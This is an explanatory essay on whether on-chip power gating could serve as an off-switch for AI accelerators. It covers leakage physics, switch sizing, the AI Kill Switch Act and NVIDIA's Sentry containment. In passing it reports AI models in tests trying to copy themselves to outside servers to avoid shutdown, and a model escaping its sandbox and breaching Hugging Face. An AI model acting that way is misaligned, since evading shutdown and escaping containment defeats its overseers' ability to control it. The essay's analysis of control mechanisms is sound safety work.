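# Power gating as a model for a physical off-switch on AI accelerators

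## How power gating works inside an AI accelerator

Power gating saves energy by disconnecting a chip's idle circuits from their supply voltage, using transistors on the chip as switches. Ordinary processors already use it to cut power to some of their circuits on command. Could the same kind of switch stop an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, when an authorized person orders it?

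An off-switch is a mechanism that lets an authorised party stop a chip from computing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that AI companies are building emergency brakes for their systems, but that there is still "no actual red button". A company can turn off a single server, while very powerful systems run across many. A switch inside every accelerator would be closer to the computation than a server's plug is, and chip makers know power gating well. They built it for a different job, however, and how well it would work as an off-switch depends heavily on the details of that job.

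### Why an idle chip still draws power

Dynamic power is the power that goes into switching. Whenever a point in the circuit changes from 0 to 1, the supply has to charge the small capacitance of the wires and transistors there, and when the point changes back, the charge runs off to ground. The total is

P = αCV²f

where C is the capacitance of the circuit, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the activity factor, the probability that a given point goes from 0 to 1 in a clock cycle. That is the form in Gomes (2013), in *Power Reduction of a CMOS High-Speed Interface Using Power Gating*, a master's thesis written at the chip-design company Synopsys. Gomes adds a small term for the instants when both halves of a logic gate conduct at once. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a tool for estimating the power of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI accelerators), relies on the same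 formula, with α standing for the share of time that a part of the chip is busy.

Leakage is current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching. Its formula, as lecture notes from the University of Maine give it, has no clock in it at all:

P = V · I_leak

A transistor that is switched off still leaks some current, because the current drops steeply when the control voltage is below the transistor's threshold but never reaches zero. In modern chips, the insulating layer under the control electrode is so thin that some current also tunnels through it. Both kinds of leakage need only a voltage across the device. Stopping the clock, which engineers call clock gating, sets f to zero and eliminates the switching term, but it leaves V and the leakage unchanged.

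For a long time leakage hardly mattered. Then designers began lowering the supply voltage, because dynamic power falls with the square of the voltage. To recover the lost speed, they used transistors with lower threshold voltages, which leaked more. According to Gomes, the supply voltage eventually stuck at around one volt, by which time leakage had become a large part of total power. *Practical Power Gating and Dynamic Voltage/Frequency Scaling* (Kosonocky, 2011), a tutorial by an engineer at the chip maker AMD, puts leakage at roughly 40% of the total power of a high-performance processor core, depending on the manufacturing process. For AI chips, the best figures come from *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025), which simulated several generations of accelerator modelled on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and found that static power accounted for 30–72% of the energy the chips used while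 they were busy.

Measurements on real hardware suggest the same thing, though less clearly. According to *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), an NVIDIA H100 with no program loaded draws about 72 watts, and the newer B200 draws 182. When a program opens a session on the chip but gives it no work, the clock speeds up and the draw rises to about 122 watts on the H100 and 234 on the B200. These readings combine leakage with power used by the board's other components and any clocks still running, so they can't show how much of the silicon has voltage on it. They do show that an idle data-centre GPU still draws substantial power. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) found raised power in loaded but idle chips across six generations of GPUs. It suggests a possible reason, which is that designers put response speed ahead of saving power because a chip in a truly deep sleep can't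 be relied on to respond quickly.

### The power switch and the virtual rail

Leakage power is voltage times leakage current. The current is a property of the transistors, so power gating acts on the voltage, bringing it close to zero for one block of circuits at a time.

Between the main supply and the block, designers put a power switch: a transistor or, far more often, a large group of transistors in parallel. The local supply line on the far side of the switch, which feeds only that block, is the virtual rail. While the switch is closed (conducting, as with a light switch), the virtual rail sits just below the main supply. The small difference comes from the switch's own resistance, and Kosonocky writes it as

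V_logic = V_supply − I · R_on

so a block that draws more current loses more voltage across its switch. When the switch opens, the virtual rail has lost its source and drains through the block.

A power switch can be a header, which sits between the supply and the block, or a footer, which sits between the block and ground. Footers use a type of transistor that passes more current for its size, so a design needs fewer of them. Headers are still common because, according to Gomes, blocks with different supply voltages can share one ground and engineers are used to treating 0 as the inactive value. The *Low Power Methodology Manual*, a 2007 handbook by Keating, Flynn and colleagues, explains that when a header is off, everything in the block sinks towards 0. When a footer is off, everything charges up instead. The manual adds that designers rarely use both together because two switches in series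 double the voltage loss, which slows the logic too much for many products.

Gomes describes two layouts for the switches, a ring around the block and an array scattered through it. AMD's Llano, a combined processor and graphics chip that Kosonocky uses as the running example, has both, with a ring around each processor core and a checkerboard of switch cells inside the graphics unit. Graphics chips have therefore had power switches among their logic for well over a decade.

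A power switch is a transistor, so it leaks some current even when open. Designers use high-threshold transistors to keep this leakage small. Kosonocky reports that measured leakage fell more than twentyfold on early Llano chips. Gomes's design, a communications interface surrounded by several hundred switch cells, cut leakage by up to 99.5%, a figure estimated by the design software rather than measured on finished silicon.

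### One cycle, from work to sleep and back

Every power-gated chip has a controller that detects when a block has run out of work and starts the shutdown sequence. The controller sits outside the block, on a supply that stays on, because it must still be running when it is time to wake the block up. In the demonstration chip described in the *Low Power Methodology Manual*, which contained an Arm processor, the controller sends a SLEEP signal and later a WAKE signal. Larger chips need more elaborate control. *Dynamic Power Gating*, Greaves's course notes from Cambridge, mentions dedicated sequencing hardware that might manage a hundred separately switched regions within one subsystem. Intel's Skylake processors have a central power-management unit with firmware (low-level code that runs on the chip's own controllers), and a smaller unit in each core that operates the core's power gate. *DarkGates*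 (Haj Yahya, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes that arrangement in detail.

The controller first makes sure that the block has finished its outstanding operations and that its clock has stopped. The block then uses no dynamic power, only leakage power.

Registers and ordinary on-chip memory lose their contents when the voltage is removed, so designers must preserve a block's state if it is to resume where it left off. They can copy the state to memory that stays powered, which takes little area but can be slow. Retention is faster: each important register gets a small, low-leakage companion cell on a live supply, which holds the bit during sleep and restores it afterwards. Flynn, in *High Performance State Retention with Power Gating applied to CPU subsystems*, a poster from Arm, reports that a conventional retention register can take up 1.3 times the area of an ordinary one, or more, and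 proposes avoiding most of the increase by keeping half of each existing register powered. Designers can also lower the voltage to a level at which memory cells still hold their data, though the cells continue to leak a little. If designers save nothing, the block wakes up blank and needs a reset.

Then the controller isolates the block. The block's output wires run to neighbouring blocks that are still powered, and once its own power is cut, those wires drift through voltages that are neither 0 nor 1. In a logic gate that receives such a voltage, the transistors connected to supply and to ground can both partly conduct, which wastes current, or the gate can produce a wrong output. Isolation cells prevent this by clamping each output to a fixed value, using an AND gate to hold a wire at 0 or an OR gate to hold it at 1. The clamps must be in place before the voltage starts to fall, which is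 one reason power gating needs a sequencer as well as a switch.

The power switch opens only at this point. The current through the supply wiring drops from whatever the block was drawing to almost nothing, and because the wires have inductance, the change disturbs the voltage supplied to the rest of the chip. Kosonocky writes the rate of change as the difference between the two currents divided by the time the switch takes to open. An idle block with a stopped clock draws only leakage current, so the disturbance is small. It would be larger if the block were calculating at full load.

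The virtual rail falls to zero gradually because the charge stored in the block has to leak away, and it leaks more slowly as the voltage drops. If the controller changes its signal early, the block may still be half charged.

Waking up runs the sequence backwards, with one complication. All the block's capacitance is now empty or nearly so, and closing the switch connects it to the supply through a very small resistance. The surge that follows is the in-rush current. To a first approximation it is

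I = (1 − n) · V / R

where R is the resistance of the path through the switch and n the fraction of the supply voltage still left in the block. With hundreds of transistors in parallel R is tiny, and the surge can pull down the supply of neighbouring circuits far enough to corrupt their data. It can also damage the wiring. The cure is to close the switch in stages, a few weak transistors first and the strong ones later, so that the rail fills gradually. In Llano, AMD could adjust the strength and duration of each stage after manufacture by setting fuses on the chip. A gentler surge means a longer wait, and so every design trades in-rush current against wake-up latency, the time from the command to restore power until the block can work again. When the rail is steady, the controller restores the saved state or resets the block, releases the clamps and restarts the clock.

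All this costs energy: the controller has to drive the control electrodes of all those switch transistors, and the supply has to refill the block. The sleep pays off only if it lasts long enough, and the shortest period for which it does is the break-even time,

T = E_cycle / P_saved

the energy cost of one round trip divided by the leakage power that the open switch avoids. For the accelerator parts that Xue and Huang designed, it ranged from 32 clock cycles for a vector unit to 469 for a complete arithmetic array, which is under half a microsecond at the clock speeds of comparable TPUs. A great deal of research on power gating is really about this quantity, that is, about predicting whether an idle spell that has just begun will outlast it. An off-switch that holds a chip down for an hour has no such problem. It can afford a slow and wasteful restart, and its designer could give up some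 of what makes energy-saving gates hard to build.

### The parts of an accelerator

The parts that power gating could disconnect vary by chip, but the main ones recur. In a TPU, large grids of multiply-and-add units called systolic arrays do the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of an AI model's work. NVIDIA's equivalent is the tensor core, and its Blackwell Ultra spreads its tensor cores over two large pieces of silicon in one package. Memories, links to other chips and a good deal of supporting logic surround the arithmetic units. Xue and Huang's simulation also shows how static energy divides among these parts.

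| Part | What it does | Share of static energy |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic arrays | Matrix multiplication | 8–14% |
| Vector units | Other arithmetic on lists of numbers | 1.9–5.6% |
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | Holds the data in current use | 15.4–24.4% |
| Controller and interface for high-bandwidth memory | Moves data to and from the memory stacks beside the chip | 9.0–22.4% |
| Links between chips | Exchange results with other accelerators | 5.3–12.0% |
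| Control logic, chip management, host connection and the rest | Runs everything else | 39.1–45.8% |

The circuits in the table's last row account for the largest share of the leakage, but Xue and Huang don't power-gate them because the chip needs them for its regular operation. This limits the energy savings, but energy savings are a poor guide to where an off-switch belongs. The systolic arrays and vector units, which do the arithmetic, account for only a modest share of the leakage. Cutting off only those parts would barely reduce an idle chip's electricity bill, but it would stop the chip from running a model at any useful speed.

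High-bandwidth memory cells gradually lose their contents unless they are refreshed repeatedly. The refresh happens in small steps, one every few microseconds, and must continue even when the controller on the accelerator is in a sleep state. Cutting power to the compute die does not by itself erase the memory beside it.

### The path of power from the facility to the die

A power switch on the die is the last of many points at which someone could interrupt the supply. According to NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, electricity reaches most data centres today as medium-voltage alternating current, for example at 35,000 volts, and transformers step it down to about 415 volts. It then passes through a backup supply and along distribution bars to the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current at 54 volts, which goes to the trays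 of chips. Converters on each tray lower the voltage further, and the last of them, the voltage regulator, delivers the roughly one volt that the logic runs on.

The industry is changing the upper part of this path. NVIDIA wants to distribute direct current at 800 volts and convert it to 12 volts right next to the GPU, because a higher voltage reduces the current a rack needs. A one-megawatt rack, which NVIDIA expects before long, would need about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts but only 1,250 at 800. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production* reported that production of the first 800-volt power racks was due to begin in the second half of 2026, for use in buildings that otherwise stay on alternating current. Equipment to feed whole rows of racks should follow in 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*.

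Voltage regulators have usually sat beside the processor, but *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of data-centre power, describes designs that put them directly underneath it to shorten the path that the current takes at low voltage. Intel, TSMC and Samsung have also developed ways to run the supply wiring along the back of the silicon, beneath the transistors. With either change, power still passes through the facility, rack, tray, regulator and die in that order.

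Power can be cut at each stage of delivery, and each stage controls a different amount of hardware. Opening a breaker at the facility stops thousands of accelerators, along with anything else on the circuit. Turning off a rack's power supply stops dozens. The voltage regulator can cut power to one chip, or to one supply line of that chip, and a power switch on the die can cut power to a single block.

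Shipped processors already combine the two finest levels. In Skylake's package sleep states, power gates have cut off the cores by C6, while the motherboard regulator that feeds them keeps running. That regulator is also off from C8 onwards, and nearly every regulator is off in C10. NVIDIA describes something similar in its RTX Blackwell graphics cards, which have separate supply lines for the GPU cores and the memory system so that the card can turn off the cores during short pauses. These are consumer products, whereas Xue and Huang blame the static losses they found in TPU-style accelerators on a lack of power management in current chips. Their own remedy exists as a simulation and a circuit layout, with the control logic tested on reprogrammable hardware.

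### Idle blocks and busy ones

All these mechanisms cut power only to idle hardware. Skylake enters C8 only after power gates have shut off every core and the graphics engine. The RTX cards turn off idle cores. In ReGate, an instruction that needs a power-gated unit wakes it automatically. Automatic waking is right for saving energy, but it would be a vulnerability in an off-switch, because anyone could turn the chip back on by giving it work.

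The commands to open a switch also come from inside the system. Idle timers, power-management firmware and, in ReGate, the compiler that prepares the AI program determine when it opens. All of them are built for whoever runs the chip, and none is designed to resist that person's control.

Haj Yahya and colleagues note that a processor shuts down automatically when its silicon reaches the temperature limit, whatever it is computing. Chip designers are therefore already familiar with abrupt stops under load. But the thermal cut-out protects the owner's property, so the owner has little reason to bypass it.

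Ordinary power gating saves energy by cutting power to a block of the chip that has finished its work, at the request of the chip's own software. An off-switch has to cut power to a block in the middle of a calculation, and may have to keep it off while the chip's owner or operator tries to restore it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator, all checking for a cryptographically signed licence, because the design has to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks" by people in possession of the chip.

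## What it means for a chip to be off

Most people would say a chip was off in either of two quite different conditions. Petrie's security blocks would halt its calculations but leave its power on. A power switch removes the voltage, but whoever runs the power controller can restore it a moment later.

Calling a chip "off" conflates three claims. The first is that the chip has *stopped*, meaning it is no longer calculating. The second is that it is *unpowered*, meaning its circuits have no supply voltage. The third is that it is *locked*, meaning it can't start calculating again until an authorised party permits it.

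An unpowered chip is always stopped, because transistors can't switch without a voltage, but clock gating can stop a chip while leaving it fully powered. A reading taken at a single moment can't show whether a chip is locked, because that depends on what would happen if someone tried to restart it. To find out, someone has to try, or know the design well enough to predict the result.

The usual ways of restraining a chip give different combinations:

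| Mechanism | Stopped? | Unpowered? | Locked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | No, only slower | No | No |
| Clock gating | Yes, while the clock stands still | No | No |
| Reset | Yes, while the reset signal lasts | No | No |
| Power gating | Yes, in the gated block | Yes, in the gated block | Only until the controller closes the switch |
| Regulator shutdown | Yes | Yes, on every circuit the regulator feeds | Only until someone turns the regulator on |
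| Licence lock | Yes, if it blocks the logic; no, if it only slows the chip | No | Yes, for as long as it withstands attack |
| Permanent disabling | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, and permission can't restart the chip either |

Clock gating is the least disruptive way to stop a chip completely. Every register keeps its value, so the calculation can resume at the next step. A reset forces the registers back to their starting values, which destroys the calculation in progress but usually leaves the contents of the larger memories unchanged. The chip starts up again when the reset signal ends.

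Permanently disabling a chip, for instance by blowing a fuse that it checks at startup, goes too far for most purposes. Even people with the authority to restart the chip could not do so, and a mistaken order would destroy expensive hardware. Of the mechanisms in the table, only the licence lock keeps a chip off and still lets an authorised person restart it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a chip's power switches cut power to the arithmetic units but leave the memory, control logic and network links on. The chip has stopped for most practical purposes, although its control processors can still do a little arithmetic. But the memory stacks still hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the network links can still send them elsewhere, so the chip does not count as off if the concern is theft of the weights.

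A chip with only its arithmetic units powered off would also be hard to recognise from outside. Going by Xue and Huang's figures, those units account for so little of the leakage that the chip would draw nearly as much power as an idle one with them still on.

Some proposals for licensing through firmware would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its full speed instead of halting it. The chip would still be calculating, but for training a large model the effect is nearly the same as stopping it, because a 100-day run would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. In principle, though, a hundred slowed chips do the work of one at full speed, so an owner with 100,000 of them would still have the equivalent of 1,000. Some harmful acts also need very little computation. A model that normally writes 50 words a second would still write one every two seconds, which is fast enough to send a command to a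 hijacked server. A rule that counts throttling as "off" therefore needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what the chips are running and how many of them the owner has.

If a chip has no power but its owner can reboot it at any time, it is in the same condition as an unplugged server. Whether that is enough depends on whom the switch has to stop. If the operators want to halt an AI system that has escaped their control, cutting the power is enough, provided the system can't work the switch, and being able to reboot the chip later is a convenience. If a government has ordered the shutdown and the operator disagrees, the chip stays off only as long as the operator chooses.

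The hardest case is a model that runs on more than one chip. A model is data, and copies of its weights can run on many chips at once. An authority could cut the power to one chip, lock it and even destroy it while the model kept running in another building. AI systems might also spread deliberately. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid a shutdown. His statement appears in the press release that announced a federal shutdown bill, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

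More routinely, a model is off while every chip is on, because a company has ended that model's processes and given the chips to another model. So a switch in the hardware can stop a model only if it reaches every chip the model could use.

### How long a power gate keeps a chip off

A power gate by itself makes a block unpowered, and therefore stopped. It also locks the block temporarily, because nothing can run there until the controller closes the switch again. The lock may be very brief if the block wakes automatically when work arrives.

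Removing the automatic waking would help only a little, because the owner could still cancel the off-switch by unplugging the server and plugging it in again. An ordinary power controller uses registers to record which blocks it has turned off, and those registers lose their contents without power. When power returns, the chip starts up in its default state, which is running.

To turn this pause into a lock, designers would have to add two things to the power switch. The chip must either keep a record of the off command that survives a loss of power or be off by default, and it must have a way to check who is asking to restore power. Designs built on expiring licences provide both by keeping the chip from working until it receives a valid permission.

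Even if the lock has to come from somewhere else, cutting the power makes the off state more robust and easier for outsiders to check. A lock that blocks the logic works only if the blocking circuits behave as their designers intended, including under attack, whereas a circuit with no voltage can't calculate, whatever its software is doing. An idle card still draws enough power for a meter to distinguish it from a completely unpowered one, but no meter can show that a card is locked.

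### What the AI Kill Switch Act asks for

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue rules for the largest AI companies. Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

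Stopping inference is the only one of these that clearly describes something happening on a chip, and it concerns one model's work rather than the whole chip. A company could end access and keep running the model for itself. The bill lists shutdown separately from stopping inference, so its drafters presumably meant something more by it, but they didn't define the term. A company could plausibly say it had shut a system down by ending some software processes.

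The text does not prescribe any hardware or require a chip to lose power. It imposes duties on companies that operate AI systems and sell access to them, so a chip maker would have none merely for making the chips.

The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated scheme that matches measures to the severity and immediacy of the danger. The mildest measure is throttling, which could limit the system's inference rate, user access or computing power. Others are disabling particular capabilities, suspending the system, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office says companies would have to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider throttling, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A power gate is poorly suited to the milder measures because a block either has voltage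 or doesn't, although a chip with many separately gated arithmetic units could turn them off a few at a time.

The Secretary could separately issue an emergency order after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control.

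A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the running record of what the system did. It would also have to warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or some other forensic review.

Suddenly cutting power to a whole accelerator would wipe its registers and memories, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to preserve evidence. The weights of a finished model are normally safe because the company keeps copies in storage. But if a model is still in training, whatever it has learned since the last saved copy exists only in the chips' memory and would be lost. Telemetry from the last seconds before the cut, which investigators would probably want most, could be lost too.

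An off-switch could avoid losing the data in memory by cutting power to the arithmetic units first and keeping the memory and network links powered until the operator has copied everything out. This partial shutdown seems a weaker form of "off" than cutting all power, but it preserves data better. The drawback is that the weights stay in working memory, ready for a restart, while the network connection is still live.

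The bill relies on financial penalties to keep a system shut down. A company that violates an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The bill applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, and at the top rate a company at that minimum would owe a full year of that revenue in 25 days. The penalties are a strong incentive, but the company would still control the switch and could restart the system before arguing its case.

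The company would also have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The bill sets no date on which an order expires and describes no other way to get permission to restart, so engineers building a lock to match it would have to devise those rules themselves.

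The bill also has a gap that affects the case its sponsors cite. According to Lieu's office, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol escaped its testing sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill exempts incidents in structured tests and covers systems that companies offer to others, but *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. An off-switch in the accelerators would not have this gap, because the same kind of chip runs both released and unreleased models.

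In late November the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on November 18, which gives the bill a sponsor in the party's leadership, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

### Other proposals, and where a switch could go

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists other recent proposals to require kill switches, including a Senate bill, S. 5417, and another House bill, from Representative Kean. Some of the proposals would let officials order the switches' use.

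They also include California's executive order, which Governor Gavin Newsom issued on September 18. MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported that it directs the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up recently enacted AI oversight laws. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, adds that state agencies had until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The order asks for recommendations but does not itself require anyone to install a switch. Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), published on September 23, announced experts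 whose task includes advancing the kill switch.

If a law names only functions, somebody still has to decide where to carry them out. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options into intervention levels, from the chips and buildings at the bottom to the software and communications that let an AI system act in the digital world. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch there and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. For example, an AI company that rents its chips can end its own software processes, but the data centre's operator controls the breakers, and the chip's manufacturer may have written the firmware that operates the power gates.

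Each level also allows both precise and blunt actions. On a network, an operator can block one address or disconnect many. In the physical infrastructure, an operator can disconnect anything from a single chip to an entire data centre, and broader actions cause more collateral damage. Power gating is more precise still, because it can cut power to one block within a chip.

But finer control is useful only to someone who knows where to apply it. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that before issuing an order, responders need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them. They also need a way to verify the result. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, it may be enough to block an address or an account, or to disconnect some chips. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that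 has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once and coordination among several owners. Chip-level precision helps least in the second case, because nobody yet knows which chips to turn off.

CSET draws a comparison with industrial plants such as refineries and chemical works, which have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The analogy holds fairly well when the operator wants the process to stop. But a refinery has no copy that could start up somewhere else, and its safety system doesn't normally have to resist the people who run the plant.

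### Quarantine with the power on

NVIDIA, which makes the most widely used AI accelerators, has put its version of an emergency stop in a separate chip. In September, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design with two layers. The software layer, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox on the main processor and limits what the agent can reach. The other layer, Sentry, is a watchdog on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network and security work. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, the BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent and the AI model it uses.

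*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how the watchdog uses that position. The DOCA Tower gateway intercepts and decrypts the agent's traffic, then checks each request against a set of rules. A companion program, DOCA Argus, inspects the memory of the agent's environment from outside, so Sentry doesn't have to rely on what the agent reports about itself. If an agent breaks the rules, Sentry can contain it within milliseconds.

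*Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) uses the popular term in its headline, but the article more accurately calls Sentry a hardware-backed safety net "rather than a universal 'off switch'". The containment NVIDIA describes acts on access and traffic, not on the supply voltage. An agent that can't reach its model can't plan its next step, although programs it has already started elsewhere may keep running. Containment therefore more or less stops the agent but leaves the chips powered and unlocked.

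For some purposes this is an advantage. Sentry keeps tamper-evident records of what the agent did, which are close to what the AI Kill Switch Act calls for companies to preserve. A power cut could easily destroy such evidence. Sentry can also single out one agent when thousands share a model, while opening the power switches on the accelerators that run the model would cut off all of them.

Sentry and an ordinary power-gating controller both sit outside the thing they stop, so a block can't stay powered by switching off its controller, and an agent can't override a watchdog on a different processor. But Sentry enforces the policies of whoever runs the data centre. It protects the operator from the agent without giving a regulator any control over the operator. It also doesn't need to interrupt a large current, because the accelerators keep serving everyone else at full load when it quarantines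 an agent.

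## Whether a power gate can carry and interrupt an accelerator's full current

Because accelerators run at very low voltages, they draw enormous currents. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts takes

I = P / V = 1,000 / 0.8 = 1,250 amperes

which is about six times what the main breaker of a large American house lets through. A power switch on the die would have to carry that current for the chip's whole working life, even if nobody ever ordered it to open. If somebody did, it might have to break the current in full flow. Carrying the current costs silicon and electricity, in amounts that engineers can estimate fairly well. The evidence on breaking it is thinner.

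### What the switch costs while it is closed

Suppose the designers can afford to lose 2% of the supply voltage, or 16 millivolts, across the closed switch. Its total resistance must then stay below

R = 0.016 / 1,250 = 12.8 microohms

and the switch turns 0.016 × 1,250 = 20 watts into heat whenever the chip runs at full power. The regulator can make up the lost voltage by supplying 0.816 volts, but the 20 watts are still gone. No single transistor on a chip comes anywhere near 12.8 microohms. Thousands of them in parallel can. With 10,000 switches, each carries 0.125 amperes and can have a resistance of 0.128 ohms.

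The newest accelerators use well over 1,000 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, NVIDIA has settled on 2.3 kilowatts for its Rubin GPU, up from 1.8. AMD hasn't disclosed the power of its competing MI455X, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it at more than 2 kilowatts, because a rack of 72 uses more than 245 kilowatts. Neither figure comes with a core voltage, so the calculation for Rubin still assumes 0.8 volts.

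| | Illustrative chip | Rubin GPU at an assumed 0.8 V |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 W | 2,300 W |
| Current through the power switch | 1,250 A | 2,875 A |
| Highest total resistance for a 2% loss | 12.8 microohms | 5.6 microohms |
| Heat in the switch | 20 W | 46 W |
| Parallel switches of 0.128 ohms | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| Current for the same power at 48 V | 21 A | 48 A |

The Rubin current is an upper estimate because the memory stacks and some other circuits probably draw part of the 2.3 kilowatts through their own supply lines.

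A loss of 46 watts is tolerable for one chip, but a company running 100,000 chips at full load would lose 4.6 megawatts as heat in the switches. Power gates used to save energy offset this loss by cutting the leakage of idle blocks. An off-switch that stays closed for years saves no energy, so it makes sense to use one set of switches both for saving energy and as the off-switch.

### How big the switch has to be

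Zamani, Tripathy and colleagues, in *ICAP*, a 2021 study of power switches for GPUs, model a closed switch as a resistor:

R = 1 / [k · (W / L) · (V_GS − V_th)]

Here W and L are the width and length of the transistor's channel, V_GS is the control voltage, V_th is the threshold voltage, and k is a constant of the manufacturing process. Doubling the width halves the resistance. If a transistor one micrometre wide had a resistance of 500 ohms (an assumed round number), a 12.8-microohm switch would need 39 metres of transistor width, divided among thousands of small cells. AMD says the MI455X has 320 billion transistors, so adding 39 metres of width is less demanding than it seems.

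Zamani and colleagues also found one very wide transistor impractical. Based on circuit simulations that used a 45-nanometre process and the components of an old NVIDIA graphics card, they chose several narrower transistors that turn on one after another. In their example of the in-rush current if all the transistors turned on at once, half the arithmetic units in a GPU core are running, the other half are off, and both halves have the same capacitance. When the switch closes, the charge spreads over both halves in less than a nanosecond, before the supply outside the package can respond, and the running half's voltage drops by half.

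The 16 millivolts also use up part of the small voltage loss a chip can tolerate. According to *Backside power delivery*, an article from the Belgian chip research institute imec, engineers judge a chip's power delivery mainly by the voltage it loses on the die. Moving the supply wiring to the back of the silicon reduces that loss, which could leave more room for the voltage drop across a switch.

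The switches could move to the back as well, where they would take no space from the logic. Chen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Feasibility of Backside Integrated LDOs*, simulated a high-performance server processor built this way. Their switches are part of regulators that adjust each core's voltage, but such switches could in principle also cut off the core's power. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the regulators from 5% to 50% of the area on the back, the peak temperature fell, and they found no thermal reason against moving the regulators there.

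GPUs may be harder to power-gate than server processors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reported that backside power worsens thermal conditions, and that experts don't yet know how badly it will affect heat removal from chips with uninterrupted workloads, such as GPUs. James Myers of imec, who also worked on the simulation, expects hot spots to become smaller and hotter. Another 46 watts of heat in the switches would make cooling harder.

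Another possible off-switch is a voltage converter built partly into the chip. On a chip that already has one, stopping it would cut the supply without adding any electrical loss, because the current would pass through no extra components. *Efficient Backside Power Delivery for High-Performance Computing Systems* (2022) describes such a converter. It reports 83% efficiency for the whole supply and attributes 66% of the losses, or roughly 11% of the input power, to the converter's power switches. Those switches turn on and off continually to convert the voltage, so a power gate that stays closed would waste far less.

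### What ReGate adds to the chip

Xue and Huang made the most detailed estimate for an AI accelerator. They modelled four generations of Google's TPUs and a projected fifth, and simulated them running language models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, recommendation systems and image generators. The simulated running times closely matched those of real TPUv4 chips (R² above 0.97), and the simulated idle and maximum power were within 10% of published values for two older generations. They used a 7-nanometre design kit for the circuit layout.

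ReGate's most elaborate gates are in the systolic arrays. Each array is a grid of small multiply-and-add units that each hold one weight. Input data move through the grid diagonally, so many units are idle part of the time. ReGate gives every unit its own power switch and three states: off, on, and an intermediate state in which only the weight register has power. The wake-up signal travels across the grid just ahead of the data. If a matrix is too small to fill the grid, the compiler pads it with zeros, and ReGate turns off the rows and columns that contain only zeros, except those that still have to pass data along.

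| Part | How ReGate saves power | Added chip area |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic arrays | Separate switch for every multiply-and-add unit | 0.68% |
| Vector units | Each unit turns off as a whole between operations | 0.13% |
| On-chip memory | Segments of 4 kilobytes turn off if unused, or sleep at a lower voltage that keeps their data | 2.5% |
| Controller and interface for high-bandwidth memory | Low-power mode that goes on refreshing the memory | Negligible |
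| Links between chips | All the links' circuits turn off together when idle | Negligible |
| Control logic, chip management, host connection and the rest | No power gating | None |

The additions come to 3.3% of the area of a TPUv4i, which Xue and Huang used because newer TPUs have no public floor plan. Each multiply-and-add unit grows by 6.36%, but the arrays of these units occupy only 10.7% of the chip, so their growth adds little to its total area.

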